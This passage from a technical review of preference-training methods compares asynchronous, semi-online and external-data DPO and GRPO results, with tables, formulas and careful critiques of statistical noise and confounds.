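| Model, task and method | Synchronous score | Asynchronous score | Time in minutes | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
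| Llama 3.1 8B, chat, online DPO | 57.2% | 57.2% | 230 → 142 | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat, PPO | 53.0% | 52.6% | 507 → 446 | 12% |
| Rho-1B, GSM8K, online DPO | 52.2% | 52.6% | 218 → 129 | 41% |

The paper describes the chatbot run as about 40% faster and the GSM8K run as about 70% faster, but the first figure is the reduction in time and the second is the increase in speed ($218/129\approx1.69$). Both runs take about 40% less time. The chatbot figure is uncertain, though, because the appendix gives times of 213 and 154 minutes, a saving of 28%.

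The equal scores did not come with more drift. On GSM8K, the divergence estimates were almost identical, and the asynchronous chatbot reached the same reward at a slightly lower divergence. One update of lag also did almost no harm in the PPO comparison, which agrees with the small difference between $N=1$ and $N=2$ in the summarisation runs.

### Refreshing every 100 updates

Lanchantin and colleagues tested longer intervals on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows its accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems, with standard errors in brackets.

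| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |

Refreshing every 100 updates performs about as well as refreshing at every update, as online DPO does. The difference of 0.2 points on Math500 is far smaller than its standard error of about 1.7. On NuminaMath, where the standard errors are smallest, online DPO is 0.3 points ahead. The standard errors come from sampling 50 answers to each problem, so they don't include variation between training runs.

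The gap to offline DPO is clearer, but the age of the responses isn't the only possible cause. In the mathematics runs, the semi-online and online versions refreshed the reference policy whenever they refreshed the sampler, so $s$ controls the age of both the responses and the reference. The offline version kept the original reference. Refreshing the reference was necessary for stability, since online DPO with a fixed reference tended to collapse into very short answers. At $s=1$, the reference is the current policy, so the margin is zero at every update. At $s=100$, the margin can grow between refreshes, and the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves in that time.

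The chat experiments kept the reference model fixed, so they are a cleaner test of stale responses. AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates. Arena-Hard is a second benchmark in which a judge model compares answers to user prompts.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
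| DPO, $s=10$ | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, $s=5$ | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |

In three of the four columns, the semi-online runs scored within about five points of online DPO and far above offline DPO. But on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, the run at $s=10$ scored seven points below online DPO, well outside the reported 95% intervals. With GPT-4-1106 as the judge, the gap between the same two models was less than two points. An interval of ten updates may therefore hurt chat performance in a way that shows up only with some judges.

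Some of the gap to offline DPO may come from repetition. The chat runs used 1,000 prompts for up to 1,500 updates of 32 prompts, so each prompt came up to 48 times on average. A run that refreshes its sampler gets new answers from a changed policy, while an offline run has only the starting model's answers. The scores also come from the checkpoint with the highest validation reward in each run, so they compare the runs at their best rather than after equal numbers of updates.

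Lanchantin and colleagues found an interval of 100 too unstable for chat with their settings, even though it worked well for mathematics.

### Why a pairwise loss may tolerate lag better

PPO and RLOO estimate how the expected reward would change if the policy changed slightly. For one prompt, this *policy gradient* is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big],$$

where the advantage $A(y)$ is how much better the response did than expected. The average is over the current policy's responses. If an older version $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ wrote them, each term needs a correction for how much more or less likely the response has become:

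$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y)}\,A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right].$$

This *importance ratio* varies greatly for long responses. If each of 500 tokens has become 1% more likely, the ratio is $1.01^{500}\approx145$, and a few responses can dominate the batch.

PPO and GRPO compute a separate ratio for each token, dividing its current probability by its probability when it was sampled, and usually clip this ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose a token in a good response had a probability of 0.20 when it was sampled and now has 0.25. Its ratio is 1.25, so it no longer contributes to the gradient. As the data age, more tokens fall outside the range and the policy learns less from the batch.

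The DPO loss has no such ratio and doesn't need one to make old comparisons valid. A label marking one summary as better than another is no less accurate after the policy changes, and under the ideal conditions described earlier, the best policy doesn't depend on which sampler supplied the pairs. Lag can still change which comparisons the policy learns from.

The missing ratio can't be the whole explanation, though. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested a version of RLOO with no ratio in its gradient, and its performance fell to zero at $N=16$. Their own version, which adds a clipped ratio, performed better. Supervised fine-tuning on the better of two responses has no ratio either, and it also did badly when trained on older responses.

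They suggest that online DPO is robust because its loss contrasts two responses. But RLOO with two samples contrasts them too. Leaving out the KL penalty, its gradient without a ratio is

$$\tfrac12\,(r_1-r_2)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_1)-\nabla\log\pi(y_2)\big),$$

while the direction in which DPO moves the policy is

$$\tau\,\sigma(-\tau h)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y^+)-\nabla\log\pi(y^-)\big).$$

For any one pair, RLOO and DPO updates point in the same direction, making the better response more likely and the worse one less likely. They differ only in how much weight they give the pair. RLOO's weight is proportional to the reward gap and doesn't change as training separates the two responses. DPO's weight never exceeds $\tau$ and shrinks as the margin grows. At $\tau=0.1$ and a margin of 30, it is 0.005.

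This limit on the weight plausibly explains why DPO stays stable on old pairs, but that's an inference from the formulas. The experiments didn't vary the weight on its own, and the methods also differ in how they treat the KL penalty. Lanchantin and colleagues kept GRPO strictly on-policy, so their results can't test this explanation either. They point out that GRPO assigns one advantage to a whole response, so the usual proof that per-token ratios give an unbiased gradient doesn't apply.

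### What lag does to GRPO

GRPO lacks DPO's tolerance for old responses, so training can suffer when it uses them. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems using responses generated 16 updates earlier. The table gives the models' average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Model | No lag | Lag of 16 | Lag of 16 with GAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.9% | 21.4% | 24.9% |
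| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.9% | 32.9% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.4% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 48.0% | 53.7% |

Larger models did not lose less here, unlike in the DPO experiments. In separate runs with Qwen3-1.7B, training collapsed after about 220 updates at a lag of 8, 150 at a lag of 16 and 130 at a lag of 32, and did not recover.

Xu and colleagues found that consecutive gradients are nearly perpendicular in synchronous training but often point in similar directions under lag. With a lag of 8, this alignment rose sharply around update 180, well before the reward fell. Old responses don't reflect what the latest updates changed, so training may keep pushing the same way and overshoot. Their method, Gradient Alignment Control (GAC), shrinks the part of each gradient that lies along the previous one and skips the update if the two are too similar. GAC restores almost all the lost accuracy,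 which suggests that much of the damage comes from overshooting and that the old responses themselves are still useful.

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, generated responses only four times in 4,096 updates, so the oldest were 1,023 updates old when training used them. On five models, ordinary GRPO scored 4 to 9 points lower than it did with new responses every four updates. With the usual clipping range, more and more tokens dropped out of the gradient and accuracy levelled off. Widening the range to between 0 and 5 restored fast early learning, but training later collapsed.

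They traced the collapse to bad responses containing a token that had become extremely unlikely under the current policy. The policy would now almost never write the text up to and including that token, but GRPO weights each later token only by its own probability ratio, so it still trains on those tokens at close to full strength. Removing the ordinary tokens after the unlikely ones prevented the collapse, but removing only the unlikely tokens did not.

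Their method, μ-GRPO, combines the wider range with a rule that ignores a bad response once one of its tokens has become less than a ten-thousandth as likely as when it was written. It matched or beat standard GRPO on four of the five models. Its accuracy was 68.6% on DeepSeek-7B, compared with 66.1% for standard GRPO, but on Qwen3-8B it was 48.2% compared with 50.3%. Since the method changes the loss as well as the lag, these results don't show that older responses are better. Tian and colleagues also picked each run's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks they report, which can hide a late collapse.

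DPO doesn't correct for unlikely prefixes either. It gives every token in a rejected response the same weight, even tokens that follow a prefix the current policy would never produce. A rejected response that was likely when it was generated can become unlikely after enough updates, and lowering its probability further then causes the squeezing effect described earlier. Stale pairs can therefore cause the same problem as some pairs in external data.

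### Updates or distance?

The results above don't suggest a single safe number of updates. GRPO lost up to seven points at a lag of 16 in one set of experiments and about as much at intervals of 1,024 in another. DPO with an interval of 100 was stable on mathematics but unstable on chat. One reason is that updates vary in size.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the interval $S$ and the learning rate $\eta$ together on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The largest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to $1/S$. If a run is only just stable with an interval of 16 and a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$, then the largest stable rate with an interval of 64 is about $5\times10^{-7}$.

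The product matters because the sampler's weights differ from the current ones by the sum of the updates since the last refresh. If each update is at most $\eta U$ in size, a lag of $k$ updates puts the weights at most $k\eta U$ apart. Song and colleagues prove that, under local smoothness conditions, the resulting error in the GRPO gradient is at most a constant times this distance. The error returns to zero at each refresh and can then build up again.

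Beyond the stability limit, the number of updates before collapse was roughly proportional to $1/\eta$ and, in the Llama runs, largely independent of $S$. Halving the learning rate can therefore double the time before a collapse without preventing it. A short test, such as the 256-update runs that Noukhovitch and colleagues used to compare losses, may make an unstable setting look safe.

Even the product of lag and learning rate is only a proxy for how far the policy has moved. Lanchantin and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for both mathematics and chat, so an interval of 100 gives the same product in both. But the mathematics runs used a much larger epsilon in the Adam optimizer. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size plus epsilon, so a larger epsilon makes updates smaller when gradients are small. Lanchantin and colleagues found that raising epsilon reduced sudden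 failures in DPO. The two tasks also differed in $\tau$, gradient clipping and whether the reference moved, so epsilon may not be the full explanation.

A more direct measure is the KL divergence from the old policy to the current one, estimated on the stored responses. DPO already computes the current log-probability of each response, and the sampler can save the old one while generating. A developer could then refresh the sampler once the divergence reaches a set level instead of after a fixed number of updates. The estimate will be somewhat noisy, because generation and training software often compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights.

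An average can also miss rare but harmful cases. Tian and colleagues found that collapse began with individual tokens whose ratios had become tiny, and these might barely affect the average over a large batch. A useful check would therefore include the most extreme ratios too, particularly in rejected responses. No one yet knows at what level either measure becomes dangerous for DPO, because the experiments on distance and collapse all used GRPO.

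### Gains per update and per hour

Old responses can be worth using even if the model learns slightly less from them. In the GSM8K run, the asynchronous trainer could make 69% more updates than the synchronous one in the same time, enough to outweigh a small loss in the usefulness of each update. The two runs scored nearly the same after the same number of samples, so the asynchronous run kept almost all of its speed advantage.

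Neither set of DPO experiments clearly shows the stronger result, that lagged responses beat fresh ones after the same number of updates with the same loss and labeller. The 58.9 for $s=100$ against 58.7 for online DPO is a tie, as is the 52.6% for asynchronous training on GSM8K against 52.2%. Lanchantin and colleagues cite *BPO* (2024) as finding that semi-online DPO could outperform on-policy DPO. But that was when training refreshed the reference policy more often, and the reference combined several sets of added weights, so the advantage may not have come from the older responses.

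With μ-GRPO, Tian and colleagues compared different intervals at a fixed total of 4,096 updates on Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Updates between refreshes | Generation stages | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 47.3% |
| 1,024 | 4 | 48.0% |
| 2,048 | 2 | 46.1% |
| 4,096 | 1 | 45.7% |

Four stages beat eight by only 0.7 points, which is too little to show that older data helped, especially since checkpoints were chosen on the same benchmarks. The drop at one or two stages suggests that refreshing the data to some extent is still worthwhile. This resembles Kim and colleagues' theory of on-policy DPO, in which a few large rounds are enough, although their theorem doesn't cover GRPO.

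When generation is the bottleneck, smaller batches can help even though they mean training on older responses, because they allow more updates on the same text. Tian and colleagues generated one fixed set of responses and compared batch sizes. Batches of 32 prompts allowed 1,259 updates and gave an accuracy of 44.2%, while batches of 256 allowed only 157 updates and gave 41.9%.

Noukhovitch and colleagues saw a similar benefit from training two or three times on each batch. At 410 million and 1 billion parameters, this raised the win rate for a given number of generated responses, but also moved the policy further from the starting model. When training was the bottleneck instead, they used the idle generator to produce four responses per prompt and trained on the best and worst. This halved the number of updates needed and, together with asynchronous generation, made training 2.5 times as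 fast as the synchronous version at the same win rate, but it also increased the KL divergence.

The largest reduction in training time in the GRPO experiments came with a loss of quality. On Qwen3-8B, μ-GRPO cut training from 58.2 to 25.9 hours but scored 2.1 points lower than standard GRPO. Whether the time saved justifies the lower score depends on how much μ-GRPO would improve with another 32 hours of training, which the experiment did not test.

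## When do responses from other models beat the model's own?

Responses from other models can include good answers that the model being trained would almost never write, unlike its own older responses. How much these answers help should depend on how good the model's own answers already are, and the effect does differ between stronger and weaker models.

### External and own pairs in every order

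Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO for two rounds, trying external preference pairs and the model's own pairs in every order. The external pairs came from UltraFeedback. To produce its own pairs, the model answered the same prompts twice at the start of the round. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through RLHF at Meta. Zephyr was a version of Mistral 7B with supervised fine-tuning only, and Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, received similar fine-tuning before the experiment.

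PairRM, a small model that compares two responses, labelled both kinds of pair, so the two sources had the same judge, unlike in Guo and colleagues' comparison of online and offline training. Each round was one pass over about 61,000 pairs, or roughly 480 updates. Sun and colleagues call the model's own pairs on-policy, though after the round's first update these pairs come from an older version of the model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the change from the previous round in brackets.

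| First round | Second round | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| External | None | 27.73 (+3.14) | 20.77 (+12.65) | 5.97 (+0.16) |
| Own | None | 34.04 (+9.45) | 13.70 (+5.58) | 4.21 (−1.60) |
| External | External | 27.83 (+0.10) | 23.77 (+3.00) | 6.44 (+0.47) |
| External | Own | 40.57 (+12.84) | 33.28 (+12.51) | 4.92 (−1.05) |
| Own | External | 36.36 (+2.32) | 22.22 (+8.52) | 5.73 (+1.52) |
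| Own | Own | 44.52 (+10.48) | 19.16 (+5.46) | 5.55 (+1.34) |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own pairs as from external ones, while Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own pairs as from external ones. In the second round, after training on external pairs, Zephyr gained much more from its own responses. This change within Zephyr is more informative than the comparison between the two models, because they also differ in size and pretraining.

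The order of the two sources also mattered. Zephyr reached 33.28% when trained on external pairs first and its own second, but 22.22% in the reverse order. Its own pairs differed between the two runs because, in the first, training on external pairs had already improved the policy that generated them. This resembles Kim and colleagues' theory, in which a first round of training on well-chosen fixed data gives the next sampler better coverage.

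### Two stages and a test for the boundary

Sun and colleagues explain these results by dividing preference training into two stages. In the *preference injection* stage, the model has learned little about what the labeller prefers and rarely writes a response that would score highly. They argue that it benefits most from diverse pairs, which show how the labeller ranks a wide range of responses. In the *preference fine-tuning* stage, the model writes good responses often enough to learn from its own samples, and the quality of the pairs matters more than their diversity. On this account, Phi-2 stays in the first stage, Llama-3 is in the second from the start, and Zephyr moves from the first to the second after training on external pairs.

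To find a model's stage before training, they propose a *boundary measurement algorithm*:

1. Take a set of prompts with two external responses each. The experiments used 2,000 prompts held out from training.
2. Sample two responses to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Have the labeller compare each of the policy's responses with each external one, which makes four comparisons per prompt.
4. Calculate the share of comparisons that the policy wins. If this boundary score is above 0.5, train on the policy's own pairs, and otherwise on the external ones.

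Zephyr's starting score was 0.40, so it won about 3,200 of 8,000 comparisons. Sun and colleagues estimate that the test takes the equivalent of 3.2% of one training epoch.

The theory behind the test starts from an ideal distribution $\pi_G$ whose log-probabilities reproduce the labeller's preferences:

$$p(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\big(\log\pi_G(y\mid x)-\log\pi_G(y'\mid x)\big).$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\pi_G$ is proportional to $e^{r}$, which is the target policy for a uniform reference and $\tau=1$. The better source of pairs is supposed to be the one closer to $\pi_G$. That distance is intractable, so the theory instead uses how often a source ranks two responses in the same order as the labeller. It also assumes that the policy and the external source each give their own response the higher probability. The policy's ranking then matches the labeller's exactly when the policy's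 response wins, so its rate of agreement with the labeller is its win rate.

Sun and colleagues checked the assumption for the policies and found that it held in 84% to 97% of comparisons. They could not check it for UltraFeedback, because its responses come from many models and the combined distribution is unknown.

With these simplifications, the score measures only which responses the labeller likes better. It does not measure diversity, which is supposed to be the reason external pairs help in the injection stage. The result also depends on the dataset and the labeller as much as on the model. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the same model can be in different stages relative to different external datasets.

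### How well the score predicts the better source

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. The table gives the boundary score before each possible round of training. (One caption in the paper defines the score as the external share, but the values fit only the policy's own share.)

| Model | At the start | After an external round | After a round on its own pairs |
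|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Zephyr | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Phi-2 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The score correctly predicted the better source in 14 of the 15 cases. For Qwen and Pythia, external pairs did better than the model's own pairs in every comparison, as predicted. Qwen's win rate, for example, rose from 5.41% to 7.24% after a round on external pairs but fell to 4.85% when the round used its own pairs. The exception was Zephyr after training on its own pairs. Its score of 0.58 predicted that another round on its own pairs would do better, but that round added 5.46 points, while a round on external pairs added 8.52.

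The stages are defined by which source works better, so stage labels alone only redescribe the results. The score makes a prediction that can be wrong, because it is computed from responses sampled before the training round. But the 15 cases are an easy test, since a rule made up after the fact, "own pairs for Llama-3 and external pairs for every other model", also gets 14 right. Zephyr is the only model whose better source changed between rounds, and the score was right in two of its three cases.

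Sun and colleagues attribute the original test's miss to response quality. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Zephyr's own responses had a length-corrected win rate of only 46% against the preferred external ones. This explanation is plausible, but their comparison used a different labeller and a different set of external responses from the original test. A developer would have to know in advance which version of the test to trust.

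Experiments with the SLiC loss gave similar results. Across Llama-3, Zephyr and Phi-2, the score correctly predicted the better source in eight of nine cases, although one of the eight was a near tie. In the ninth, Llama-3's score of 0.66 after a round of training on external responses favored its own pairs, but training on them cut its win rate from 28.88% to 12.66%. The same sequence with DPO raised the win rate to 40.57%, so the loss can matter more than the source.

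### Which differences exceed the noise?

Some of the differences are too small to interpret. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, and a different selection would give slightly different win rates. *SimPO* (2024) reports a standard deviation of 0.7 points for a model with a length-controlled win rate of 6.2%, and 1.3 to 1.4 points for versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *AlphaPO* (2025) reports similar values and specifies that they reflect variation over instructions, so they don't include differences between repeated training runs.

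Phi-2's gain of 0.16 points from external pairs is well within this noise. After the first round, its two versions differ by 1.76 points. If each has a standard deviation of 0.7 and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.0, so the result is suggestive at best. Testing both versions on the same prompts may reduce this error somewhat. Pythia's gaps between the two sources are 0.26 to 0.58 points, at win rates of 1% to 3%. All six comparisons for Phi-2 and Pythia favour external pairs, which is weak evidence for a real effect, but neither model learned much from either source.

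The first-round gaps for Llama-3 and Zephyr, 6.3 and 7.1 points, are too large for the choice of prompts to explain, but answer length could explain Zephyr's. Its average answer grew from 824 characters to 1,903 after training on external pairs, but only to 1,278 after training on its own. AlpacaEval's length correction can misjudge an individual model, although it improves the rankings overall. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, where people compare models.

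The correction needs both long and short answers from each model to estimate the effect of length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) suggests that it may be inaccurate when a model writes too few of either, and that this may have been the case for a model whose answers had grown by 1,883 characters on average. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed. A shift of that size could account for much of Zephyr's first-round gap, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

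### Diversity, quality or contrast?

To separate diversity from quality, Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr on a third set of pairs, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote both responses. These pairs were less diverse than UltraFeedback by the study's measure, but their quality was higher. GPT-4 Turbo preferred a random Llama-3 response to UltraFeedback's chosen response 59% of the time, after correcting for length.

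| Author of Zephyr's training pairs | Gain in the first round | Gain in the second round, after UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's models | +12.65 | +3.00 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +5.41 | +8.55 |
| Zephyr itself | +5.58 | +12.51 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that diversity matters most at first and quality later. In the first column, the Llama-3 pairs added less than half as much as UltraFeedback, so better external responses aren't enough by themselves.

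The second column is harder to interpret because UltraFeedback is the only external dataset the paper describes for the main experiment. The second external round therefore appears to have reused pairs that Zephyr had already trained on, while the other two sets were new to it. In another run, Zephyr trained first on its own pairs and then on UltraFeedback, which added 8.52 points, almost the same as the Llama-3 pairs in the table. Zephyr's starting point was different in that run, but the gain of 3.00 may be small more because the pairs were repeated than because Zephyr had entered a new stage.

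"Diversity" also has an unusual meaning here, which is the average difference between the log-probabilities a model gives the preferred and rejected responses in a pair. This average fluctuated more during training for UltraFeedback, while it stayed near zero for the Llama-3 pairs. But positive and negative differences cancel. If the preferred response's log-probability is 50 higher than the rejected one's in one pair and 50 lower in the next, the average is zero even though the responses in each pair are very different. Length also affects the measure, because each extra token lowers a response's log-probability.

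What it captures is closer to contrast within a pair than to the range of responses in the dataset. Contrast could explain the first-round results too. UltraFeedback's pairs usually set one model's answer against another's, while the other two datasets compare two samples from the same model. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived a formula that shows why this could matter. Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the distributions of preferred and rejected responses, and assume that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from them. The optimal DPO policy is then

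$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{q^+(y\mid x)}{q^-(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\tau}.$$

If the two distributions are nearly the same, the ratio is close to 1 and the pairs provide little signal for moving away from the reference, however good the responses are. Zephyr may therefore learn less from two good Llama-3 answers that differ only slightly than from a good answer paired with a mediocre one.

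The quality of the preferred responses still limits the result. When $\tau=1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the formula reduces to $\pi=q^+$, so the trained policy is only as good as the preferred responses. Pan and colleagues found experimentally that better preferred responses consistently improved DPO, while the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. A weak model limited to the better of two of its own samples may have few good responses to learn from.

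In the first round, Llama-3's pairs helped Zephyr about as much as Zephyr's own pairs. In the second round, Zephyr's own pairs produced a score four points higher on the length-controlled measure, but the raw win rates were almost identical (36.85% and 37.03%). So when each pair consists of two samples from one model, it may not matter much which model that is. An 8-billion-parameter model may also be too weak to show the benefit of expert responses.

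### Pairs from a much stronger author

*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares training Mistral-Base on its own responses with training it on responses from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Mistral-Base, like Zephyr, is a version of Mistral 7B with supervised fine-tuning only. Both models generated five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model selected the best and worst of each model's five as a pair. Mistral-Base reached a considerably higher length-controlled win rate with Qwen's pairs than with its own.

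This comparison is cleaner than the one between UltraFeedback and the model's own pairs, because both datasets here contain the best and worst of five samples from a single model. Qwen's pairs did not have the extra contrast that comes from mixing models, so the higher quality of its responses probably accounts for much of the gain. A difference in contrast between Qwen's samples and Mistral's may still have contributed.

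For models with more post-training, Qwen's pairs were no better than the model's own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 46.9% with Qwen's pairs and 48.1% with its own, while Gemma-2-9B-it scored 65.8% with Qwen's and 68.4% with its own. The Llama-3 gap is smaller than the benchmark's noise, and the two Llama-3 versions score within 0.1 points of each other on Arena-Hard. Before DPO, Llama-3 scored 22.6% and Gemma 47.9%, so Qwen's pairs still gave most of the improvement that the models' own pairs did.

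Wang and colleagues blame the mismatch between Qwen's responses and the policy, and argue that this mismatch does less harm to a model with little post-training. They measured it with the weight from Zhou and colleagues' method, which is close to 1 for a typical response from the policy. With Gemma as the policy, the weight averaged 0.91 on Gemma's own responses and 0.54 on Qwen's.

The choice of external model made a larger difference than the choice between Gemma's own responses and Qwen's. Gemma scored 65.9% with pairs from Llama 3.3 70B, almost the same as with Qwen's, but only 57.2% with pairs from Athene-70B. All three external models are far larger than Gemma, so a model's size does not guarantee useful pairs. A result from one external dataset is also weak evidence about external data in general.

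Small models do not always need another model's responses either. Gemma-2-2B-it scored 50.7% when trained on Qwen's pairs and 50.4% when trained on its own. SmolLM2, with 135 million parameters, scored about 1% with either set, which is too low for a meaningful comparison. The amount of earlier post-training may matter more than size, but the experiments did not vary it separately from size.

Zhang and colleagues tested a weaker external model by training EuroLLM-9B on pairs from aya-3B. In the multilingual runs, these pairs raised scores on structured tasks by an average of 0.2 points across seven languages, compared with 0.4 for EuroLLM's own pairs. They attribute the gap to the source of the responses and rule out quality. But aya-3B is smaller and scored lower on the same tasks in every language, and they sampled its responses at a much lower temperature, so response quality and the contrast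 within each pair remain possible explanations.

Wang et al. and Sun et al. both compare other models' responses with responses that the trained model wrote just before the training round. Neither study shows a benefit from the model's own older outputs. Zephyr's gain came from other models' answers, which an earlier Zephyr would not have supplied.

### An external opening and the model's own continuation

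Training data can also mix responses from other models with the model's own. *SIMPLEMIX* mixes whole pairs from both sources, while Wang and colleagues combine the sources within a single response. In their method, InCo-DPO, the stronger model writes the first few tokens of an answer, usually two, four or eight, and the model being trained continues from there. A reward model then picks the best and worst of five such answers per prompt for ordinary DPO training.

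The idea is that the opening of a response can determine much of what follows. In one example, the model refused to answer a prompt that asked for a specific event, but described one in detail when given the opening "A few years ago". In a sample of Llama-3 responses, the reward for the first 100 tokens correlated at 0.81 with the reward for the full response. Some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical, which inflates the correlation.

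Wang and colleagues also lowered the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 0.6 to keep the continuation closer to what the policy would normally write. For comparison, they had the policy paraphrase complete answers from Qwen. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B-it.

| Training responses | Average reward | Consistency weight | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4% | 56.8% |
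| Qwen's | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8% | 54.6% |
| Qwen's opening, Gemma's continuation | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9% | 60.8% |
| Gemma's rewrite of Qwen's answer | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4% | 56.9% |

Starting responses with a few external tokens gave most of Qwen's advantage in reward with almost no loss of consistency. Longer openings raised the reward further, up to about 50 tokens, but the trained model did best with openings of ten tokens or fewer. Two of these mixed responses per prompt worked about as well as five of the model's own.

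The method also raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 48.1% to 50.6%, and Gemma-2-2B-it from 50.4% to 56.1%. On prompts from HelpSteer2, a later version of the HelpSteer dataset, Gemma-2-9B-it improved from 56.7% to 64.0%. The Llama-3 gain is not much larger than the benchmark's noise, but the other gains are less likely to be noise.

Some of the improvement may come from tuning. Wang and colleagues searched over learning rates and opening lengths for InCo-DPO, while the runs on the models' own responses used settings recommended in earlier work. The lower temperature was not essential, since Gemma still scored 70.6% when it continued Qwen's openings at a temperature of 0.8.

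The rewritten answers worked much better with Zhou and colleagues' weighted loss, which raised Gemma's AlpacaEval 2 score from 68.4% to 75.7%. With the same loss, Gemma scored 73.1% when trained on continued answers. On Arena-Hard, training on continued answers still gave the higher score, 63.7% compared with 61.0% for rewritten answers.

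## Which tasks and which kinds of pair favour off-policy data?

An average win rate can hide opposite effects on different tasks. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) trained the same models with the same loss on either external pairs or the models' own pairs, then compared the results by type of prompt.

### Reasoning and open-ended tasks

Li and Khashabi started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with supervised fine-tuning only. The external pairs came from UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a pool of 17 models. For the other dataset, each starting model answered the same 60,000 or so prompts before training. Li and Khashabi call these pairs on-policy, but after the first update they come from an earlier version of the model. One reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, labelled both datasets, and each run made one pass over the same number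 of pairs.

GPT-4o-mini sorted AlpacaEval 2's prompts into 16 categories so that tasks could be compared. The table shows the differences in length-controlled win rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in four of these categories.

| Category | Better source | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Own | 5.7 points |
| Coding | Own | 7.0 points |
| Creative writing | External | 2.9 points |
| Recommendations | External | 3.3 points |

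To explain this pattern, Li and Khashabi suggest that a model's own responses help most on tasks with a right answer, while external responses help most on tasks where people can reasonably prefer different answers. Answer length doesn't explain the pattern, because the advantage of using pairs of the model's own responses did not grow as answers got longer.

These differences are uncertain because each category has only about 50 prompts on average, which raises the benchmark's usual standard deviation for similar Llama models from about 1.35 points to about 5.4. No single difference is convincing with that much error, although using the same prompts for both models reduces it somewhat. The pattern has some outside support, since Li and Khashabi based their hypothesis on earlier papers before running the test. However, they expected almost no difference on open-ended tasks, so the advantage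 of external data there was a surprise.

The judge also compares answers to mathematics prompts without checking them against a solution, so the first row shows a preference and not accuracy.

### Mixing the two sources

Li and Khashabi combined the two sources because each seemed to help with different tasks. Their method takes half the training data from each source, keeps the total the same and runs ordinary DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback (UF) or HelpSteer2 (HS2).

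| Method | Tülu, UF | Tülu, HS2 | Llama, UF | Llama, HS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External pairs | 14.2 | 14.7 | 27.9 | 24.8 |
| Own pairs | 15.2 | 15.3 | 27.3 | 25.1 |
| HyPO | 18.1 | 18.2 | 27.9 | 27.2 |
| DPO-Mix-P | 17.3 | 17.8 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| SIMPLEMIX | 20.6 | 21.1 | 29.4 | 29.1 |

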